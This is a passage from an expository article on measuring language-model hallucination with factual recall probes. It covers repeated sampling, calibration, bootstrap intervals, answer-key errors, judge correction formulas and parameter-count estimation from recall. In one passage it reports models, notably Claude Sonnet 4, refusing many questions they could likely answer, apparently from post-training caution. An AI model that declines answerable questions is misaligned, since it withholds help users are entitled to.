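Farquhar and colleagues found that the method worked about equally well on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they used older models and didn't separate the two kinds of error. Their averages could therefore hide a change in the mix of errors between model sizes.

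Asking a second model can help catch errors that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. In a small example, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The models gave three different titles, years and universities, and none had the right title or year. Comparing models would not catch an error that they had all learned from the same misprint.

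Consistency can also make the less accurate of two systems look better. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked several systems 93 questions about contracts, 12 times each. JEV gave the same answer all 12 times on 84 questions, and Sonnet, a language model, did so on 76. But 17 of JEV's consistent answers were wrong, compared with six of Sonnet's, so Sonnet was right every time on slightly more questions (70 against 67). These questions tested reading rather than recall, but the same thing could happen with questions about birth dates.

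### Does frequency match correctness?

If a model has good confidence calibration, an answer it gives in 70 of 100 replies to the same question should be right about 70 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70 percent of the days when the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, ran this test with the SimpleQA questions. They asked OpenAI's models each question 100 times at temperature 1, took the most common answer, and checked whether more frequent answers were more often correct. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. The larger models were better calibrated, with GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o mini and o1-preview ahead of o1-mini. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly matched. When asked to state their confidence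 as a percentage instead, the models consistently overstated it.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024. The method also matched answers by exact text, so "4 May 1871" and "May 4, 1871" would count as different answers. That lowers the measured frequency of an answer, which could make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

More recent work suggests that post-training matters at least as much as size. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters the same questions repeatedly and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models were no longer reliably calibrated after post-training, or when they reasoned in writing before answering.

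The researchers' explanation starts from how base models are trained. Suppose a base model's most common answer appears 70 percent of the time but is right only 60 percent of the time. Giving that answer slightly less probability would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and training tends to find such easy improvements. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Written reasoning makes that hard, because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. Post-training pursues other goals, such as producing answers that people prefer, so it doesn't have to preserve the match between how often an answer appears and how often it is right. The researchers proved part of this argument and supported the rest with experiments.

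The gap between OpenAI's full-size and mini models could therefore come partly from differences in post-training. A well-calibrated model can also make many errors. If a model gives five different dates equally often and one is correct, each date appears in 20 percent of its replies and has a 20 percent chance of being right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but four out of five replies state a false date.

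### Sometimes right, usually wrong

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, studied questions that a model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. They used 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and asked each one for both 2020 and 2022. Ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each answered these 200 prompts 150 times at temperature 1, giving 300,000 replies. Less than 1 percent of the replies were some form of "I don't know."

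The researchers kept a prompt for a given model only if it produced at least five correct and five wrong replies. On these prompts, an average of 80.9 percent of replies were wrong, ranging from 66.4 percent for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to 87.6 percent for Mistral 7B. Size made little difference within two model families. The rate was 85.9 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 86.3 percent for Gemma 2 27B, while it was 78.0 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and 78.5 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. However, each model had a different set of retained prompts, so close comparisons between models are unreliable.

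Ricco and colleagues conclude that the models had the facts and failed to retrieve them. That may be true of many prompts, but five correct replies out of 150 is only 3 percent. A model that knew nothing about the 2020 season could easily guess the winner of the Spanish football league that often, because a few clubs win it nearly every year. The prompt also asked for extensive, detailed answers, and the judge marked any reply containing a false claim as a hallucination, so a reply could name the right winner and still count as wrong because of an invented score. The 80.9 percent is better read as evidence that one correct reply is a poor predictor of the next than as a general hallucination rate for small models.

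Repeating questions on different days can also catch changes that a single session would miss. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It judged the answers on five criteria, including consistency, accuracy and whether the information was current. Many answers were reliable, but there were a handful of clear failures of consistency, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The test doesn't measure recall alone, because several questions concerned British policies and entitlements, where the right answer can change. Developers can also update a chatbot during ten weeks, so a changed answer need not come from sampling.

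### Repeats are not extra people

Suppose a tester asks a model for the birth years of 100 people, ten times each, and 300 of the 1,000 replies are wrong. The error rate is 30 percent. If all 1,000 replies were independent, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 2.8 percentage points

That margin is too narrow. A model that gets Brenner's birth year wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, so its second reply about her adds less information than a first reply about somebody else. If every person has m replies and the correlation between two replies about the same person is ρ, the number of replies is effectively divided by

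1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten replies per question and a correlation of 0.6, the divisor is 6.4. The 1,000 replies then carry as much information about the error rate as 156 independent ones, and the margin grows to 7.2 points. Asking for 1,000 people's birth years once each would take the same number of replies and bring the margin back to 2.8 points. At the same correlation, asking 22 questions 70 times each is worth about 36 separate questions, and more repeats could never raise that above 37. Repeats are useful for studying guessing, but asking about more people is better for estimating an average.

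In practice, a tester doesn't need to know the correlation. A method called the bootstrap takes it into account by resampling people rather than replies:

1. Draw 100 people at random from the original 100, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the replies about each person together, including replies to other questions about them.
3. Calculate the error rate for this new sample.
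4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

To compare two models, the tester should use the same people for both in each draw and record the difference between the models' error rates. Otherwise the interval will usually be wider than necessary.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for a Google DeepMind test of easy reasoning and vision tasks. The test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and the researchers resample whole families. The bootstrap fails when a model has a perfect score, because every new sample is also perfect and the interval has zero width. For those cases they use the Wilson interval, a standard formula. By that formula, success on all 136 families is still compatible with a true rate as low as 97.3 percent.

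### Wrong on average, or wrong at least once

Model X gave Brenner's correct birth year in seven of ten replies. A tester calculating a hallucination rate could count this as 30 percent wrong, as correct because the most common answer was right, or as wrong because at least one reply was wrong. *Place Matters*, for example, evaluated only the most common of ten replies, so it would have recorded no error for Model X.

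The gap between how often a model is wrong on average and how many people it is wrong about at least once depends on how its errors are distributed across people. Suppose two models never abstain and are both wrong in 20 percent of replies. The first is always wrong about one person in five and always right about the rest. The second has a 20 percent chance of being wrong in each reply, whoever the reply is about.

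| | Wrong on average | Wrong at least once in 5 tries | Wrong at least once in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors always on the same people | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors spread evenly | 20% | 67% | 89% |

If a model has a probability p of being wrong about a person, the chance of at least one wrong reply in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The tester has to calculate this for each person and then average the results. Applying the formula to the overall error rate of 20 percent would give 89 percent for both models in ten tries, which is badly wrong for the first model.

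With n replies about a person, of which w are wrong, the estimate for any k up to n is

1 − C(n − w, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. For Model X, with three wrong replies out of ten, the chance of at least one error in four tries is 1 − 35/210, or 83 percent.

Kelly and colleagues use formulas of this kind to compare being right at least once with being right every time. They gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models. From the replies, they estimated each model's chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct replies. The last column below, calculated from the first, shows what would happen if every reply were equally likely to be wrong.

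| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times | All 16 if errors struck evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on a single try but by 29 points when every reply has to be right. All four models do much better in the fourth column than in the last, so each model repeatedly fails particular prompts. On average, about half the shortfall comes from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

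These tasks involve counting objects and following simple rules, so the percentages don't measure recall of birth dates, but the same statistics apply. "Right at least once" is the most lenient measure. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that with enough independent repeats, a correct answer is almost certain to appear. But someone still has to recognize it. Every prompt that Ricco and colleagues kept had at least five correct replies in 150, so all of them would pass the "right at least once" test, even though four in five replies were wrong.

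Recall probes also need to treat abstention differently from Kelly and colleagues, who count a refusal as a failure. Their rule makes sense for easy tasks, and it lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. But a model that gives Brenner's correct birth year six times out of ten and says it doesn't know the other four times has never hallucinated, even though it wasn't right every time.

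## How answer keys, judges and difficulty levels are calibrated

A factual recall probe can mismeasure hallucination because its answer key is wrong, its judge misgrades a reply, or a question that seems obscure is just ambiguous. Calibrating a probe, which is separate from confidence calibration, means checking its answer key, judge and difficulty levels against cases where testers already know the right result.

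### Mistakes in the answer key

When OpenAI built SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the judge had made a mistake in 15 cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions. For instance, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years. From these 28 cases, the researchers estimated that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty.

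An answer key that is faulty for 3 percent of questions hardly matters when testing a weak model, but it does matter for a strong one. If a model gives a false answer to 5 percent of questions and the judge marks every answer to a faulty question wrong, the recorded error rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.9 percent. More than a third of those errors come from the key.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test to 1,000 questions:

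| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Drop near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source pages restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Drop questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that all the leading models get right | 1,000 |

Most of these questions had nothing wrong with their answers. The original set contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and after the first few, each additional question added little information. A third of all answers were dates, so a model that was particularly weak on dates would have scored badly overall.

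Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12 percent, because their answers were ambiguous or conflicting. That is four times OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions. Haas and colleagues applied a stricter standard, dropping numerical questions when sources differed from the key by more than 5 percent. Their earlier steps probably also raised the share of faulty questions, because when they had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Good models tend to fail a question when its key is wrong, so choosing hard questions also raises the proportion of wrong keys.

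For the remaining numerical questions, the researchers added a range of acceptable answers. Counts up to 50 generally have to match exactly, medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1 percent, and very large ones by about 5 percent. If the key gives 8,282 United Nations volunteers, a reply of 8,333 now counts as correct. However, a rough guess can sometimes be counted as recall.

These changes moved scores in both directions. Removing conflicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 56.5, and adding numerical ranges raised it further to 58.4. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to the 55.1 it had scored on the original test, even though the answer key had been corrected.

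The selection of hard questions may also have biased scores against some models. A model used to find hard questions will usually score lower on them than an equally knowledgeable model that wasn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both used to choose the questions, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 may share gaps in knowledge with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Compared with the original test, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9.

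A rare fact may have no single right answer to put in the key. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) therefore tests how many of the verified accounts of such a fact a model can recall. A simpler probe can list every defensible answer in its key or leave the question out.

### Checking the judge against people

Judges are usually reliable on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently labeled 400 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between the judge and each of them. The judge showed no sign of favoring its own answers. Lists are harder to grade. In *ListQA* (2026), the judge matched people on 92.8 percent of 3,313 items, a kappa of 0.79, and was slightly too strict. Judges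 varied much more on Monperrus's biography.

An agreement figure doesn't show which way the judge errs. For that, a tester needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the necessary counts for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
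|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of answers, but it recorded an error rate of 37.9 percent where people found 28 percent. It accepted 85 percent of the answers that people accepted (sensitivity, 61.2 / (61.2 + 10.8)) and rejected 96.8 percent of those that people rejected (specificity, 27.1 / (0.9 + 27.1)). Some of the answers it rejected were true but not specific enough.

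### Correcting an observed error rate

Let e be the error rate the judge reports, ε the true rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. The judge reports an error when it rejects an incorrect answer or wrongly rejects a correct one, so

e = ε × s₀ + (1 − ε)(1 − s₁)

Solving for the true rate gives

ε = (e + s₁ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, written in terms of accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating prevalence from imperfect measurements, such as medical screening results.

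Suppose the judge from the legal test reports a 20 percent error rate for another model. If its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.818 = 6.1%

Most of the apparent errors were correct answers that the judge rejected. Correcting for these mistakes matters less when errors are common. For example, it lowers a reported error rate of 60 percent to 55 percent.

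An imperfect judge also makes models look more alike. It multiplies the true gap between them by s₁ + s₀ − 1, called Youden's J. Lee and colleagues use an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. With that judge, a small model that gets 10 percent of answers right appears to get 36 percent, and a large model that gets 60 percent right appears to get 66 percent. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, which would make size seem less important than it is.

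The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human grades. With n replies in the test, and human grades for m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect replies, the standard error is roughly

√[e(1 − e)/n + ε²s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + (1 − ε)²s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

In the example above, suppose the test has 1,000 replies and people have graded 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. The estimate becomes 6.1 percent, plus or minus 8.6 points, so the true rate could be close to zero. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating sensitivity. Grading 1,000 correct replies instead of 100 would cut the margin to 4.0 points, while grading more incorrect ones would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues suggest first grading a pilot sample of about ten replies of each kind, then deciding how to divide the remaining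 grading between them.

The formula handles two grades, but most recall probes have a third for abstention. A tester then needs to know how often the judge gives each grade to replies that are really correct, wrong or abstentions. For example, Haas and colleagues told their judge to grade a reply as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. Grading such replies as wrong would raise the model's conditional hallucination rate.

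### When one correction does not fit two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how measuring a judge's errors once and using the result for every model can go wrong.

Suppose a small and a large model are both wrong 30 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the correct answers from each. It rejects 95 percent of the small model's wrong answers but only 80 percent of the large model's, perhaps because they sound more plausible. The measured error rates are then 32 percent for the small model and 27.5 percent for the large one. If the tester corrects both using the judge's acceptance and rejection rates for the small model, the error rates become 30 and 25 percent, which widens the false gap between the models from 4.5 points to 5.

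Fiedler found much larger differences in a real test. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A J of 0.09 means the judge's grades carry almost no information. In this case study, applying the same correction to both models could even rank the less accurate one higher, with apparently high confidence.

The safest course is to have people grade a sample of each model's replies. This removes much of the saving from reusing one calibration, but it lets the tester compare J across models before trusting the result. Fiedler's simulations also support another method, PPI++, which uses human grades of replies from the model under test and stayed more stable when the judge was poor.

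### Seven tiers of obscurity

Testers can calibrate difficulty levels by sorting facts according to which models know them, because Wikipedia page views can't rank obscure people reliably. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, did this in Incompressible Knowledge Probes (2026), a set of 1,400 questions designed to estimate a model's size from what it recalls. The facts are "incompressible" because a model can't work them out from a rule and has to store each one.

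The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, because a language model has trouble writing questions that go beyond its own knowledge. Another 557 come from Wikidata, 345 concern computer science researchers, and 97 are manual or supplementary additions. Six reference models set the boundaries between tiers:

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Example |
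|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Research field of Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion parameters | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Research field of Jeffrey Helt |
| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

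Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one missed, since such questions were often ambiguous. This check removed about 15 percent of candidate questions. It also biases the test somewhat toward the expected result, because it discards facts that larger models recall less well than smaller ones.

The researcher questions ask for a person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. If they asked only for the field, a model could often be right by guessing an answer such as "computer architecture". Li gives one point for the right field with a verifiable detail and half a point for the right field without one. Li left out machine learning researchers, whose work probably appears unusually often in models' training text.

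Errors in the answer key are especially troublesome here because they can make a question look more obscure than it is. Wikidata listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia lists 2017. If the key lists 2015, models that correctly answer 2017 are marked wrong, and the question ends up in a harder tier. When Li corrected answers like this one, the questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5.

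An answer key's accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. In Li's checks of obscure Wikidata entries against the web, every river mouth and about 95 percent of founding years were correct, but only a quarter of company headquarters were. The headquarters were often out of date. Wikidata also sometimes named the foundry that cast a sculpture instead of the sculptor. These checks covered only about 120 entries, so the percentages are rough.

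The academic database OpenAlex listed 16 people in tier 7 as computer scientists, but their profiles belonged to people in other fields, such as a chemist and a virologist. A model that said it had never heard of a computer scientist by one of those names was giving a sensible answer, so Li replaced all 16.

### From a recall score to a number of parameters

A model's overall accuracy A is the average of its seven tier scores. In the current version, Li fitted a straight line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

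A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The intercept of 0.242 is back-calculated from Li's published estimates. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy. The line accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li runs the formula in reverse:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

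An accuracy of 56 percent gives an estimate of 100 billion parameters. The 90 percent interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, from roughly 31 to 320 billion. Because the fit uses the logarithm of model size, an error of five percentage points in accuracy, from whatever cause, doubles or halves the estimate.

Li also tested the line by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent were within a factor of two. Some predictions were far off, such as the one for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but was predicted from its score to have about 18 billion. The method is less reliable for closed models above a trillion parameters, because there are very few open models that large to fit the line to.

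The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in total or active parameters. In the fit, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in these models' scores, and active parameters explained 41 percent. This supports the idea that facts are stored across all the experts, but the difference is smaller than it looks because most of the models had similar active counts, which makes any trend harder to see.

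### A replication finds a hidden floor

The first version of Li's study estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who posted on LessWrong in 2026, reran the analysis from Li's published code and found that one scoring rule contradicted the paper and that many questions had doubtful answers.

In that version, a wrong answer cost a full point. Li wrote that tier scores could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. For two invented models on one tier of 200 questions, the effect looks like this:

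| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score without floor | Score with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 120 | 60 | (20 − 120) / 200 = −0.50 | 0 |
| Large | 120 | 40 | 40 | (120 − 40) / 200 = 0.40 | 0.40 |

The floor cuts the gap between the models from 0.90 to 0.40. It also gives the small model, with its 120 false answers, the same score as a model that refused all 200 questions.

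In the real data, models with under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it. The average for models with over 500 billion parameters changed much less, from 0.57 with the floor to 0.51 without it. Raising the small models' scores made the line flatter, so the same difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in size. An extra 0.1 in score multiplied the estimated size by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it. The floor therefore greatly inflated the estimates for models that scored above the open ones.

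The floor also made the method look more precise. Removing it lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90 percent interval from a factor of 3.0 in each direction to a factor of 5.7.

The replication also flagged 131 doubtful questions, 9.4 percent of the total. Of these, 86 were about researchers who shared a name with another researcher who had many citations. The other 45 used a Wikidata label that belonged to at least three items. For the question of which country Cape Simpson is in, the answer key gave "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Other faults were harder to find automatically. The key gave Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a point.

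Removing the floor and the 131 questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimates for most other top closed models to between 1 and 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence take the size of the change as evidence that the method can't yet support such estimates, including the new one for GPT-5.5.

They also noticed a possible bias in the judge, which gave Anthropic's models the top grade on researcher questions about 16 points more often than the median developer's, perhaps because Claude tends to mention more supporting details. This would be the problem Fiedler describes, where a judge grades the same knowledge differently depending on who wrote the answer.

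### Li's reply and the revised scoring

Li accepted the criticisms and explained that he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He had originally chosen the settings that best fitted the open models, but now recalculated the estimates under different penalties, with and without the floor, and with two sets of open models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he wrote that "no single point estimate is honest."

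The revised study does not penalize wrong answers, so tier scores cannot be negative and the floor has no effect. A small penalty would fit the open models slightly better, with an R² of up to 0.936, but Li preferred a rule with nothing to adjust.

His own audit used stricter tests for shared names and flagged 89 questions instead of 131. Removing them narrowed the interval slightly and changed individual estimates for leading models by less than 5 percent. The floor had been a much bigger problem than the doubtful questions.

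The estimates below are in trillions of parameters. The true sizes of the first two models are public, so they provide a check.

| Model | True size | First version | Replication | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 0.68 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Undisclosed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.74 |

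In all three versions, GPT-5.5 has the largest estimated size of the closed models here, but the estimates differ more than sixfold. Estimates vary even under the no-penalty rule. In his reply, Li had calculated 7.6 trillion parameters under that rule, before he cleaned the questions and added more open models to the fit.

Dropping the penalty for wrong answers makes sense for estimating a model's size, since neither a wrong answer nor a refusal shows that the model has stored the fact. But the resulting score would be no use for measuring hallucination because, like any score based on accuracy alone, it treats wrong answers and refusals the same.

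### Refusals make a model look smaller

The new rule leaves one serious bias. When a model declines a question it could have answered correctly, the probe counts the fact as missing. Suppose a model could answer 70 percent of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 760 billion parameters on Li's line. If it declines a fifth of the questions it could answer, its accuracy falls to 56 percent and its estimated size to 100 billion.

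Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and refused 15 percent of the tier 5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent and refused 85 percent of them. Taken literally, the line would make the older model more than 20 times as large as the newer one, but it is much more likely that post-training made Claude Sonnet 4 more cautious.

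But the probe can't show how many of the refused answers Claude Sonnet 4 actually knew, and some of the older model's extra points may have been lucky guesses. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. The questions about researchers also encourage refusals, since they include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

Penalizing wrong answers reverses the bias, and no choice of penalty can separate how much a model can recall from how readily it answers. As Li raised the penalty from zero to two points, his estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, rose from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion. His estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always answers, fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. The Opus figure is lower than the one in the table above because it is for the version that doesn't reason before answering.

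### What held up

The replication found the same main trend: recall among open models rises roughly with the logarithm of their size, whichever scoring rule is used. Benjamin and Lawrence put R² between 0.78 and 0.92, depending on the choices made, so the relationship is strong even at the lowest estimate.

Models of a given size have not become noticeably better at recalling these facts. Earlier work on a "densing law" had claimed that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general performance halves about every three months. If that held for factual recall, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 15 percentage points a year. In Li's revised data, which cover 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated rise is 1.6 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 4.0. Benjamin and Lawrence got similar results from the first version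 after allowing for differences between developers and between model families.

The data don't quite justify concluding that there was no improvement, because at the top of that interval a year of progress would help almost as much as doubling a model's size. They rule out anything close to the densing law on this test. They don't refute the law for other abilities, although Li's first version suggested they did, because the original claim wasn't about recalling obscure facts.

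### Estimating size without an answer key

Testing models on famous texts instead of obscure facts avoids some of these difficulties. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives a model fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checks whether it predicts the next word. The right answer is the next word in the book, so there are no shared names or conflicting sources, and no judge has to interpret the reply. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, which also reduces differences in training data.

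Nikolić combines the results for many texts and fragment lengths into one index and fits a curve that predicts the number of parameters from that index. On 19 dense open models, the curve had an R² of 0.95. He then tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and it never overestimated a model's true size.

The method gives only a lower limit on a model's size, so a result of 500 billion parameters is compatible with a model of 2 trillion. It also depends on size mattering more than differences in training, which is easier to check for open models than for closed ones.

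## How much more larger models recall

Li's fitted line for Incompressible Knowledge Probes predicts recall from size alone, adding about 16 points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in parameters. The gain from size should also depend on how often a fact appears in the training text, because a small model may already recall the most famous facts and even a large one may miss the rarest.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how recall depends on model size and on how often a fact appears in the training text. The researchers searched the training text of several open models for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both,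 and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did. On questions with over 100,000 such documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model.

To check that the documents themselves made the difference, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the training documents relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. It did clearly worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. These models are long out of date, but both effects reappear in newer work.

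### Ten references on each of 24 topics

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines model size and frequency in one formula. It tests recall of scholarly references, whose authors, titles and dates a program can look up in public databases.

The 24 topics cover six themes, with four topics each, running roughly from broad to narrow. In education, for example, they are "Education", "Girls education", "School dropout" and "School dropout prevention in rural areas". The researchers had no access to any model's training text, so they used the number of works on each topic in the OpenAlex database as a substitute. OpenAlex lists 5.9 million works for "Education" and 32 for dropout prevention in rural areas.

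For each topic, the researchers asked every model to "List 10 different relevant scholarly references" in a standard format, with no commentary. They tested 38 model configurations, counting three Qwen models twice because each ran with and without written reasoning. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, and removing duplicates left 8,829.

Asking only for a list gives a model little room to abstain. GPT-5 Nano declined to list references on biometric voter registration, the only refusal among the 912 combinations of model and topic. The scores therefore measure how much a model recalls when pressed to answer, not how often it would abstain when it can't recall.

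### How a reference gets its score

SourceVerify, an automated checking service, looked for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly works. It then compared the details field by field. If wᵢ is the weight of a field and vᵢ is the result of the comparison, the score is

authenticity = max(0, Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

The title and the identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the venue 0.15 each. A match scores 1, an abbreviation 0.75, a partial match 0.5, and a contradiction −1. A field that SourceVerify can't assess scores 0, and fields that the model left out don't count.

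Suppose a model gives a real paper's title and year, names only some of its authors, puts it in the wrong journal and gives no DOI. The reference's authenticity score is (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.47. If the authors were all wrong as well, the score would fall to 0.07. A score near zero can therefore mean either a badly garbled reference to a real paper or a complete invention.

The final score, called quality, is authenticity multiplied by relevance. Kimi K2, which was also one of the models tested, rated each reference as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). People agreed with it on whether a reference was relevant at all for 96.3 percent of references. They often disagreed about full and partial relevance, but changing the value of a partly relevant reference from 0 to 1 hardly altered the ranking of the models.

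Four people also checked SourceVerify's results on 288 references. SourceVerify agreed with 94.4 percent of their ratings (kappa 0.887). In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one wrong detail. It accepted no invented references in this sample, but it missed 11 percent of the real papers. If it misses papers on obscure topics more often, perhaps because databases cover them less well, the scores would exaggerate the effect of rarity.

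Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. The other four authors ran the validation to limit this conflict, and the published agreement figures exclude Smith's ratings. The team released the graded references from the open models, so outsiders can repeat the check.

### A law with two inputs

Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

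quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

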